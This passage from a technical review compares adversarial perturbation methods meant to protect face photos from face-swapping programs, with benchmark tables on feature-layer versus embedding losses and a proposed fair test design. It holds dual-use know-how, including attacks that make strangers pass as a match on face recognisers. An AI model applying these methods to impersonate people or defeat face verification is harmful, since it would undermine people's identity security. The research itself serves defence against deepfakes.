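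The embedding distance that FaceSwapGuard extends is much stronger than the cross-entropy loss used on classifiers. Zhong and Deng trained the same ResNet-50 design on four photo collections and used each encoder as a surrogate against the other three. The embedding loss was more successful than cross-entropy on all twelve pairs, in both one-step and thirteen-step attacks. The pair described earlier, where it was twice as successful as cross-entropy, had the highest success of the twelve.

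The label attack is at a disadvantage because the people in the test photos do not appear in the training collection and so have no class of their own. Zhong and Deng therefore ran the second person's photo through the classifier and pushed the first photo towards whichever training identity it returned. The attack thus aims at a third person who resembles the intended one, and another encoder may not have been trained on that third person.

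Zhong and Deng then improved the embedding attack without adding any layers to the loss. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the share of strangers who passed as a match at ε = 10 was:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Class labels, one step | 5.5% |
| Class labels, iterative | 11.2% |
| Embedding, one step | 13.1% |
| Embedding, iterative | 27.8% |
| Plus momentum | 39.1% |
| Plus momentum and random transformations | 78.7% |
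| Plus momentum, transformations and dropout | 88.3% |

Dropout here switches off a random share of the activations in the surrogate's convolutional layers at every step, so each step attacks a slightly different network. The versions with dropout ran for up to 1,500 steps and the plain iterative attack for 13, so some of the last gain may come from the extra steps.

Random transformations doubled the success rate, and they also had a large effect in FaceSwapGuard. Using them only in the multi-layer attack would therefore make the added layers look more effective than they are. The choice of surrogate also matters. The iterative embedding attack averaged 50.7% with the encoder trained on VGGFace2 and 7.8% with the one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a smaller dataset.

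### Attacking one middle layer of a face recogniser

Li and Shao make the case for a middle layer on faces. Their Attention-aggregated Attack uses importance weights, as the strongest classifier attacks do, but takes them from the similarity between two embeddings because an encoder has no class score. To stop a photo from matching another photo x_r of the same person, the attack runs as follows:

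1. Run a momentum attack on the embedding for N steps and keep the images x_0 to x_{N−1}.
2. For each image, compute how the similarity to x_r changes with each activation in one middle feature map F_l, and add up these gradients to get the weights I.
3. Go back to the clean photo and search within the pixel budget for the image x′ with the lowest weighted sum of activations.

With E as the surrogate encoder, the weights and the objective are

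$$I=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial \cos\big(E(x_n),E(x_r)\big)}{\partial F_l(x_n)},\qquad \min_{x'}\ \sum I\odot F_l(x')$$

Li and Shao found that a surrogate's attention moves to other parts of the face as the noise builds up. They argue that summing the gradients across steps covers features that other recognisers may use. Fixed weights keep all of these features under attack, whereas an ordinary attack may suppress a feature at one step but not at the next.

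They tested the method on 3,000 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of news photos, at ε = 8 with ten steps. The main comparison uses FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, with each serving as the surrogate for the other three. One baseline is the momentum attack on the embedding. Another, from the *RobFR* benchmark, also hides small random squares around the eyes, nose and mouth at every step. Averages over the twelve pairs of surrogate and target are:

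| Attack | Same person no longer matches | Stranger passes as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, momentum | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| Embedding, hidden squares | 71.9% | 49.6% |
| Middle layer | 75.9% | 53.0% |
| Embedding, momentum, random transformation | 74.7% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, hidden squares, random transformation | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Middle layer, random transformation | 81.3% | 57.7% |

The middle-layer loss beat the embedding loss by about 5 points, with or without a random transformation of the input. At a smaller budget of ε = 4, with the lightweight network MobileFace as surrogate, the middle-layer attack made three other networks fail on 44.1% of same-person pairs, compared with 38.6% for the embedding attack. Adding three transfer-boosting techniques to both attacks left the gap at 5.5 points.

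These gains are smaller than those on classifiers, where Wang, Guo and colleagues' importance weights beat a momentum attack by 12 to 37 points at twice the budget. A likely reason is that the embedding loss is a stronger baseline than cross-entropy, as Zhong and Deng's results suggest. Li and Shao's attack computes extra gradients to obtain its weights, so part of its lead may come from the added computation.

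Li and Shao varied the attacked layer on one surrogate and measured success on nine targets. Attacks on layers near the middle transferred best, and success fell towards both ends of the network. In the main experiments, they attacked the end of the second of four stages in a ResNet-50, somewhat earlier than the layers that work best in classifiers. In several ArcFace-style networks, they attacked block 19 of the main body. A 50-layer network of that design has 24 blocks of two convolutions each, so block 19 is late but not among the last few.

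In these results, a sum over the last few layers looks less promising than an attack on one well-chosen middle layer. However, Li and Shao's loss also includes a direction for each activation, which FaceSwapGuard's lacks. Li and Shao did not test an undirected distance at the same layer, so it is unclear how much of the 5 points comes from the choice of layer and how much from the weights.

### Where recent protections act

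Most face-swap protections published since FaceSwapGuard attack the final embedding of a face recogniser. Several also attack parts of the swapping program unrelated to face recognition.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, sum the cosine similarities of the embeddings from eight ArcFace encoders, one for each combination of four network sizes and two training collections. Their attack also changes the lighting. A relighting network takes nine numbers that describe the light falling on the face, and the attack adjusts seven of them together with the pixel noise. This gives the search more options without making the noise more visible. They set ε to about 5.

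They justify using recognisers by arguing that swapping programs differ more from one another than recognisers do. In one of their comparisons, an attack succeeded if the swapped face resembled at least one of 999 other people more than it resembled its source. Seven earlier attacks at a budget of about 13 succeeded on between 1.7% and 37.5% of photos, compared with 1.6% for unaltered photos. They report that their attack, AIR, beat all the earlier ones with the smaller budget.

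Jeong, In and colleagues, in *FaceShield* (2025), combine four losses aimed at different components:

- the face detector that finds and crops the face;
- the embeddings of several ArcFace encoders;
- the top layer of CLIP, a general image encoder that some diffusion programs use to read the source photo;
- the cross-attention in the middle of the diffusion network, the mechanism that feeds information about the source face into the new picture.

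*Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VoidFace, which has a similar list of targets. It attacks the first and last blocks of the diffusion network instead of the middle, and it changes the cross-attention's keys and values, the two arrays computed from the source identity. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) introduces FaceDefense, which combines the identity embedding with a diffusion model's error in predicting the noise to remove, and edits facial attributes to hide the perturbation.

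| Defence | Part of the face recogniser attacked | Other parts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| FaceSwapGuard | Last layers and embedding | None |
| *NullSwap* | Embeddings of ArcFace and FaceNet | None |
| AIR | Embeddings of eight ArcFace encoders | None |
| FaceShield | Embeddings of several ArcFace encoders | Face detector, CLIP, middle cross-attention |
| FaceDefense | Embedding | Diffusion noise prediction |
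| VoidFace | Embeddings of several ArcFace encoders | Face detectors, cross-attention, first and last diffusion blocks |
| ID-Eraser | ArcFace embedding | None |
| SRAP | Embedding | Image autoencoder |

Only FaceSwapGuard sums distances over several layers of a recogniser. This may be because the embedding works well enough, or because nobody else has tried the sum. None of the other seven defences includes a test of it.

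Results from different papers are hard to rank even when the papers use the same loss. In Luo and colleagues' tests, four face recognisers still identified the right person in an average of 30.1% of photos protected with ID-Eraser, 56.5% of those protected with *NullSwap* and 88.0% of unprotected photos. But they left *NullSwap* out of their test on swapped faces. On the four face-swapping programs that appear in both papers, *NullSwap* reports better results. The ArcFace similarity between swaps made from protected and clean photos was 0.217 for *NullSwap* and 0.419 for ID-Eraser on SimSwap, and 0.398 and 0.625 on E4S. The two papers used different recipient photos, so the comparison is only rough.

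Studies also disagree on the best surrogate. FaceNet worked better than ArcFace in *NullSwap*, where four recognisers identified an average of 59.7% of the photos when the network was trained on FaceNet's embedding alone, and 66.7% when it was trained on ArcFace's. Averaging the two losses gave 64.6%, and weighting them adaptively gave 56.5%. Luo and colleagues found that ArcFace worked better than FaceNet. Changing the surrogate can therefore shift results by as much as adding layers did in FaceSwapGuard, and in either direction.

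### Ablations of the added feature terms

FaceShield and VoidFace both attack activations inside the diffusion network as well as the embedding, and both papers include tests of what the activation terms add. These activations belong to the generator, so the tests do not establish what a recogniser's middle layers would contribute.

Jeong and colleagues removed one loss at a time and measured the similarity between the swapped face and the source. Lower values mean better protection:

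| Losses used | SimSwap | InfoSwap | DiffFace | DiffSwap | FaceSwap | IP-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.243 | 0.163 | 0.194 | 0.072 |
| Without the embedding loss | 0.512 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.175 | 0.217 | 0.040 |
| Without the cross-attention loss | 0.168 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.076 |

Removing the embedding loss nearly eliminated the protection on SimSwap and InfoSwap, whose unprotected similarities were 0.544 and 0.431. Removing the cross-attention loss changed the similarity by at most 0.029, and on SimSwap the protection improved slightly without it. Removing the CLIP loss raised SimSwap's similarity to 0.544, the same as with no protection, which is odd because Jeong and colleagues list SimSwap among the programs that take their identity features from ArcFace.

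Jeong and colleagues also compared attacks on layers at different depths of the diffusion network, at ε = 4. They give no scores for this comparison, but judged from sample pictures that attacking the middle layers disrupted the swap more than attacking the early layers, the late layers or all layers at once. That attacking more layers did not help fits the pattern in classifiers.

In VoidFace, Wang, Hu and colleagues added the losses one after another. Similarity to the source was 0.3537 with the detector loss, 0.3073 after they added the embedding loss, 0.2977 after the cross-attention loss and 0.2942 after the intermediate-feature loss, which uses two diffusion blocks. The embedding loss accounts for 78% of the total fall and the intermediate-feature loss for 6%, but these shares depend on the order, because a loss added last can only reduce the similarity that remains. The intermediate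 features affected image quality more than similarity. The last two additions lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the unprotected swap, from 32.2 to 27.3.

These ablations favour prioritising the embedding when a defender wants to hide an identity. In FaceSwapGuard, using the recogniser's own layers removed a little under a third of the remaining matches, a larger proportional gain than the generator's features gave in FaceShield or VoidFace.

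### Blur, compression and purification

A perturbation has to keep working despite any changes to a photo after someone posts it. Social networks compress images, and an attacker can try to remove the noise, which researchers call purification.

Wang and colleagues blurred FaceSwapGuard's protected photos with Gaussian kernels of several sizes and compressed them at several quality levels. The match rates stayed low and stable. The blur test is mild, though, because the search already included random blur of the same kind. The researchers did not repeat either test without the intermediate layers, so it is unclear whether those layers make the noise more durable.

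Jeong and colleagues designed FaceShield's noise to survive JPEG compression by keeping only its slowly varying components. Compression at quality 75 weakened the protection a little, raising the similarity to the source from 0.243 to 0.259 on DiffFace and from 0.072 to 0.112 on IP-Adapter. Wang, Hu and colleagues report only minor losses in protection for VoidFace under compression, resizing and reduced colour depth. Cho and colleagues remove the finest-grained parts of the noise at every step of SRAP, which made the protection less sensitive to moderate compression.

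Luo and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on ID-Eraser, including JPEG quality as low as 20, added noise and blur kernels up to 11 pixels wide. Across these tests, recognisers identified between 25.6% and 30.1% of the photos, with the lowest rate after blurring. However, blur alone makes faces harder to recognise, and Luo and colleagues do not give the rate for clean photos with the same blur.

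The *NullSwap* paper has no blur or compression test in its main text. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that purification methods other than compression and resizing could still remove FaceShield's noise.

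## Comparisons under equal conditions

Most published gains for feature losses come from papers that introduce an attack, each with its own choice of baselines, settings and target models. Two benchmarks, from 2023 and 2026, re-run many attacks under shared settings, but only on image classifiers.

### Feature losses against cross-entropy in the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran every attack on the same 1,000 photos with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and ε = 16. The baseline is the momentum attack on cross-entropy. The table gives the share of perturbed images that each target mislabelled. The last three targets are defended. One is a classifier trained on adversarial images, and the other two remove noise, HGD with a trained denoiser and DiffPure with a diffusion model.

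| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 40.0% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Regression-guided | 63.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 39.3% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| FIA | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% | 19.2% | 12.1% |
| NAA | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 40.3% | 25.8% | 12.6% |
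| RPA | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 23.6% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 72.2% | 44.6% | 43.8% | 56.8% | 28.1% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 66.3% | 22.2% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 78.0% | 26.0% |

Every feature-based attack in the table beat cross-entropy on VGG-16, but on the other targets the first four were only slightly better than cross-entropy, or worse. The newer four beat it on every target. RPA is FIA with its weights averaged over images masked in patches of several sizes, and that change alone nearly doubled FIA's success on Inception-v3.

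TAP, the attack in the benchmark with the loss most similar to FaceSwapGuard's summed loss, fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than 93% of the time and Inception-v3 64.8% of the time. It fooled ViT 15.2% of the time, almost the same as cross-entropy alone. The summed distance helped a great deal against other convolutional networks but hardly at all against the transformer.

The attacks' scores differ little against the adversarially trained classifier. Even plain I-FGSM, the weakest attack, scores 39.7%. Such classifiers also mislabel more clean photos than ordinary ones do, so many of these errors are probably unrelated to the noise.

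Most attacks in the comparison use the momentum search, but Wang, Ge and colleagues kept an attack's own search procedure if it had one. Some feature losses in the weaker rows may therefore have run without the baseline's momentum.

### Better searches with the output loss

An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and improve the search. The same benchmark includes attacks that transform the image before each gradient computation, attacks that look for a flat region of the loss, and attacks on several surrogates at once:

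| Attack | What it adds to cross-entropy | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated image blocks | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% | 32.4% |
| L2T | A learned mix of transformations | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 85.5% | 42.1% |
| OPS | Transformations plus random perturbations | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
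| MEF | A search for flat regions of the loss | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 44.3% |
| Plain ensemble | Four surrogates | Surrogate | Surrogate | 32.2% | 63.0% | 20.6% |

DIM, the oldest of the transformation attacks, did better than ILA, FIA and NAA on Inception-v3, ViT and all the defended models. BFA, the best feature loss, clearly beat DIM but did worse than L2T, OPS and MEF on every target in the table. BFA beat the plain ensemble on ViT, 52.7% to 32.2%, even though the ensemble used four surrogates and BFA used one.

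Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between categories, because an attacker can combine a feature loss with a transformation. Their benchmark does not test such combinations. Its success rates also don't account for computation, and many of the strongest attacks compute gradients on several copies of the image at each step. The two tables do show that attacks with an output-only loss are not inherently weak. The momentum baseline that most feature papers use is a weak version of such an attack.

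### TA-Bench: how the gains shrink

The older benchmark, TA-Bench, tests more directly whether feature losses still help once the search is strong. It uses ten surrogates instead of one, and it tests each feature loss with two different searches. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. TA-Bench covers more than 30 attacks but predates BFA and P2FA, and the 2026 review covers a larger and newer set.

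The ten surrogates include older convolutional networks, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, four vision transformers and a network without convolutions or attention. Each is used to attack the other nine, with ε = 8 and 100 steps, on 5,000 photos that all ten label correctly.

For the stronger search, Li and colleagues tried many combinations of image transformations and momentum with cross-entropy. The best combination adds random noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads, shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It computes a single transformed copy per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than plain I-FGSM. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets, where lower means a stronger attack:

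| Loss | Plain I-FGSM search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| TAP | 91.3% | 51.5% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| Regression-guided (ILA++) | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |

Under the plain search, NAA cut accuracy by 19 points more than cross-entropy did, and it ranked first among all attacks that change the loss or the gradient computation. Under the strong search, its lead disappeared. TAP and FIA became clearly worse than cross-entropy, and only the regression-guided attack still beat it, by less than one point. Three of TA-Bench's four authors developed that attack in earlier work, though such a small lead does little to make it look good.

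Part of the explanation may be that random transformations and feature losses are both meant to keep the noise from fitting quirks of the surrogate, so adding the second helps less. This overlap alone would not make FIA worse than cross-entropy, however. FIA's fixed weights may also be unable to make use of the varied images that a strong search produces, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

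Results also differed widely between surrogates, which the averages don't show. Under the plain search, NRDM, the plain one-layer distance, and cross-entropy both averaged 91.58%. NRDM did better than cross-entropy from ResNet-50 (82.2% against 87.8%), VGG-19, Inception-v3 and the network without convolutions, but worse from the other six surrogates, including all four transformers. TAP was similarly split, doing better from five surrogates and worse from the other five.

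With the strong search and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TAP did much worse than cross-entropy, leaving the targets with 63.3% accuracy against 35.7%. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, TAP did better, leaving 27.3% against 33.6%. FIA did worse than cross-entropy with EfficientNetV2, leaving 76.9% against 53.0%. A paper that tested only one surrogate could therefore have found either TAP or cross-entropy to be better.

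Changing the surrogate mattered at least as much as changing the loss. Under the strong search, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with a Bayesian method left the targets with 27.1% accuracy, compared with 35.7% for the standard one. But the ranking of surrogates, like that of losses, could reverse between searches. An adversarially trained surrogate was the best choice under the plain search, leaving the targets with 47.5% accuracy. Under the strong search it was worse than the standard ResNet-50, at 43.0%.

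### Five ways a comparison becomes unequal

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared layers for FIA by their success against the target models, shortlisted a few middle layers, and made the final choice from the results, which a real attacker would not have. The choice of layer matters a great deal. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested a newer importance-weighted attack on Inception-v3 and found that success dropped significantly on all targets when the attacked layer was beyond the Mixed 6a block.

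TA-Bench handles this better, though not perfectly. Li and colleagues tuned each attack's settings on 500 photos kept apart from the test photos, but they tuned against the same models they targeted in the main results. Their conclusions held on 15 further models.

**Weak or under-iterated baselines.** Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found that the usual numbers of steps are arbitrary. In their targeted tests on DenseNet-201, an attack that combines momentum with random resizing succeeded less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time when run longer. Over 100 steps, it did slightly worse than another attack, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had the same running time.

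Comparisons under equal conditions also show how much a baseline can gain from information its competitor already has. One published attack used four surrogate models to guide its queries to the target, and beat an older attack that used none. Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four surrogates by trying transferred images first. The older attack's average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for the newer attack.

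When an attack computes gradients on many transformed copies of the image, its improvement can come from the transformations even if it is credited to a new objective. Li and colleagues examined three such attacks and found that cross-entropy outperformed all of them when given the same transformations and the same number of gradient computations. FaceSwapGuard's ablation avoids this error by testing the layers both with and without the random transformations.

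Many papers test only older architectures, namely ResNets, Inception networks and VGG. Li and colleagues note that their conclusions would have been different if they had done so too. In the comparison of plain distances, for example, three of the four surrogates that favoured NRDM belong to these families. ArcFace and FaceNet also use residual and Inception-type networks, so the classifier results that favour feature distances are the relevant ones for those surrogates. Those results may stop being relevant if face-swapping programs move to transformer encoders.

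An attack's success rate can be much lower in targeted tests than in untargeted ones, so mixing the two distorts comparisons. BFA, the best feature loss in the untargeted tests, fooled VGG-16 94.1% of the time. When Wang, Ge and colleagues used it to target one chosen wrong class, it succeeded 4.2% of the time on VGG-16 and only 24.8% on its own surrogate. ILPD's success rate fell from 87.4% to 0.5%.

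The targeted tests only partly support the claim in their summary that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the final scores. CFM, which mixes the features of clean photos into those of the perturbed image, reached 54.2% on VGG-16, far ahead of the rest. But FFT, which strengthens the chosen class's features at a middle layer, reached 11.5%, while an attack that raises the chosen class's score reached 22.8%. The score-based attack also beat FFT on the other two unseen convolutional networks and on all four transformers.

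### A fair test of a sum over the last layers

None of these benchmarks includes a face encoder or varies where a sum of layers starts. A test that did both could settle most of what FaceSwapGuard's ablation leaves open. The objective needs explicit layer weights w_i:

$$\max_{x_p}\ \sum_{i=k}^{K} w_i\,D\big(F_i(x_p),F_i(x_s)\big)$$

Every version of the attack should use the same mask, transformations, surrogate weights, photos and pixel budget, although the formula omits the mask and transformations. A sensible first surrogate is a 50-layer ArcFace encoder with 24 blocks followed by the embedding.

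The experimenter would vary k, the layer where the sum starts, from the embedding to the last block and then back to the first. Two more versions are worth running at each k, one with block k alone and one with block k plus the embedding. If block k plus the embedding does as well as the whole sum, the layers in between contribute nothing. If block k alone does as well, the embedding term is unnecessary too.

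The experimenter should run the sweep once with every layer weight w_i set to 1, as in FaceSwapGuard, and once with each layer's distance divided by the size of its clean feature map. For both runs, the experimenter should report each layer's share of the loss and of the pixel gradient at the start and end of the search, to show whether one layer dominates.

The summed loss has 48 settings, from 24 starting blocks and two weightings, so the output-only embedding loss should also get 48, such as the combinations of four step sizes, three momentum strengths and four numbers of transformed copies per step. Otherwise, the summed loss could look better by luck. Suppose all 48 of its settings were equally good and each measured success rate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest measured rate would then be, on average, between 6 and 7 points above its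 true value, and an untuned rival would get no such advantage. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the settings are tested on the same photos and their errors would be correlated.

The experimenter would choose k, the weights and the embedding loss's settings on a few validation encoders, then keep these values fixed. The final test would use new faces and other encoders with different architectures and training photos. Encoders that share the surrogate's backbone belong in a separate group.

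One backward pass computes the gradient of the whole sum, so extra layers add little computation, but extra transformed copies add a lot. Both losses should therefore get the same running time, long enough for success on the validation encoders to level off. Success on the surrogate is a poor signal for stopping. Suya and colleagues found that it reaches 100% almost at once, while success on the target can keep rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, while the surrogate's loss was still climbing.

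Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary files before testing, because some papers score images with pixel values that such files can't store. Each encoder should also crop and resize the photo in its usual way. In TA-Bench, restoring the target models' own resizing and cropping raised their accuracy under I-FGSM noise from 86.2% to 87.8%. The effect could be larger for faces, since face detectors crop much more tightly.

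A comparison should use both losses to protect the same photos, count how often the results differ, and include enough photos to measure the difference reliably. If the results differ on 10% of photos and the overall success rates differ by 4 percentage points, the standard error of that 4-point difference is about 3 points with 100 photos and 1 point with 1,000. Several swaps made from one photo count as one photo in this calculation.

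The first score should be the match rate between each protected photo and another photo of the same person, which involves only the unseen encoder. The face-swapping programs should be tested second, because a loss that does best on the first score could still do worse on these programs if the generator discards the change it makes. Suya and colleagues also advise testing hard cases, because nearly every attack succeeds close to 100% of the time on easy ones. For faces, that means testing a budget of about 4 as well as FaceSwapGuard's 9, and reporting attempts to make a photo match a chosen stranger separately from attempts to make it match nobody.
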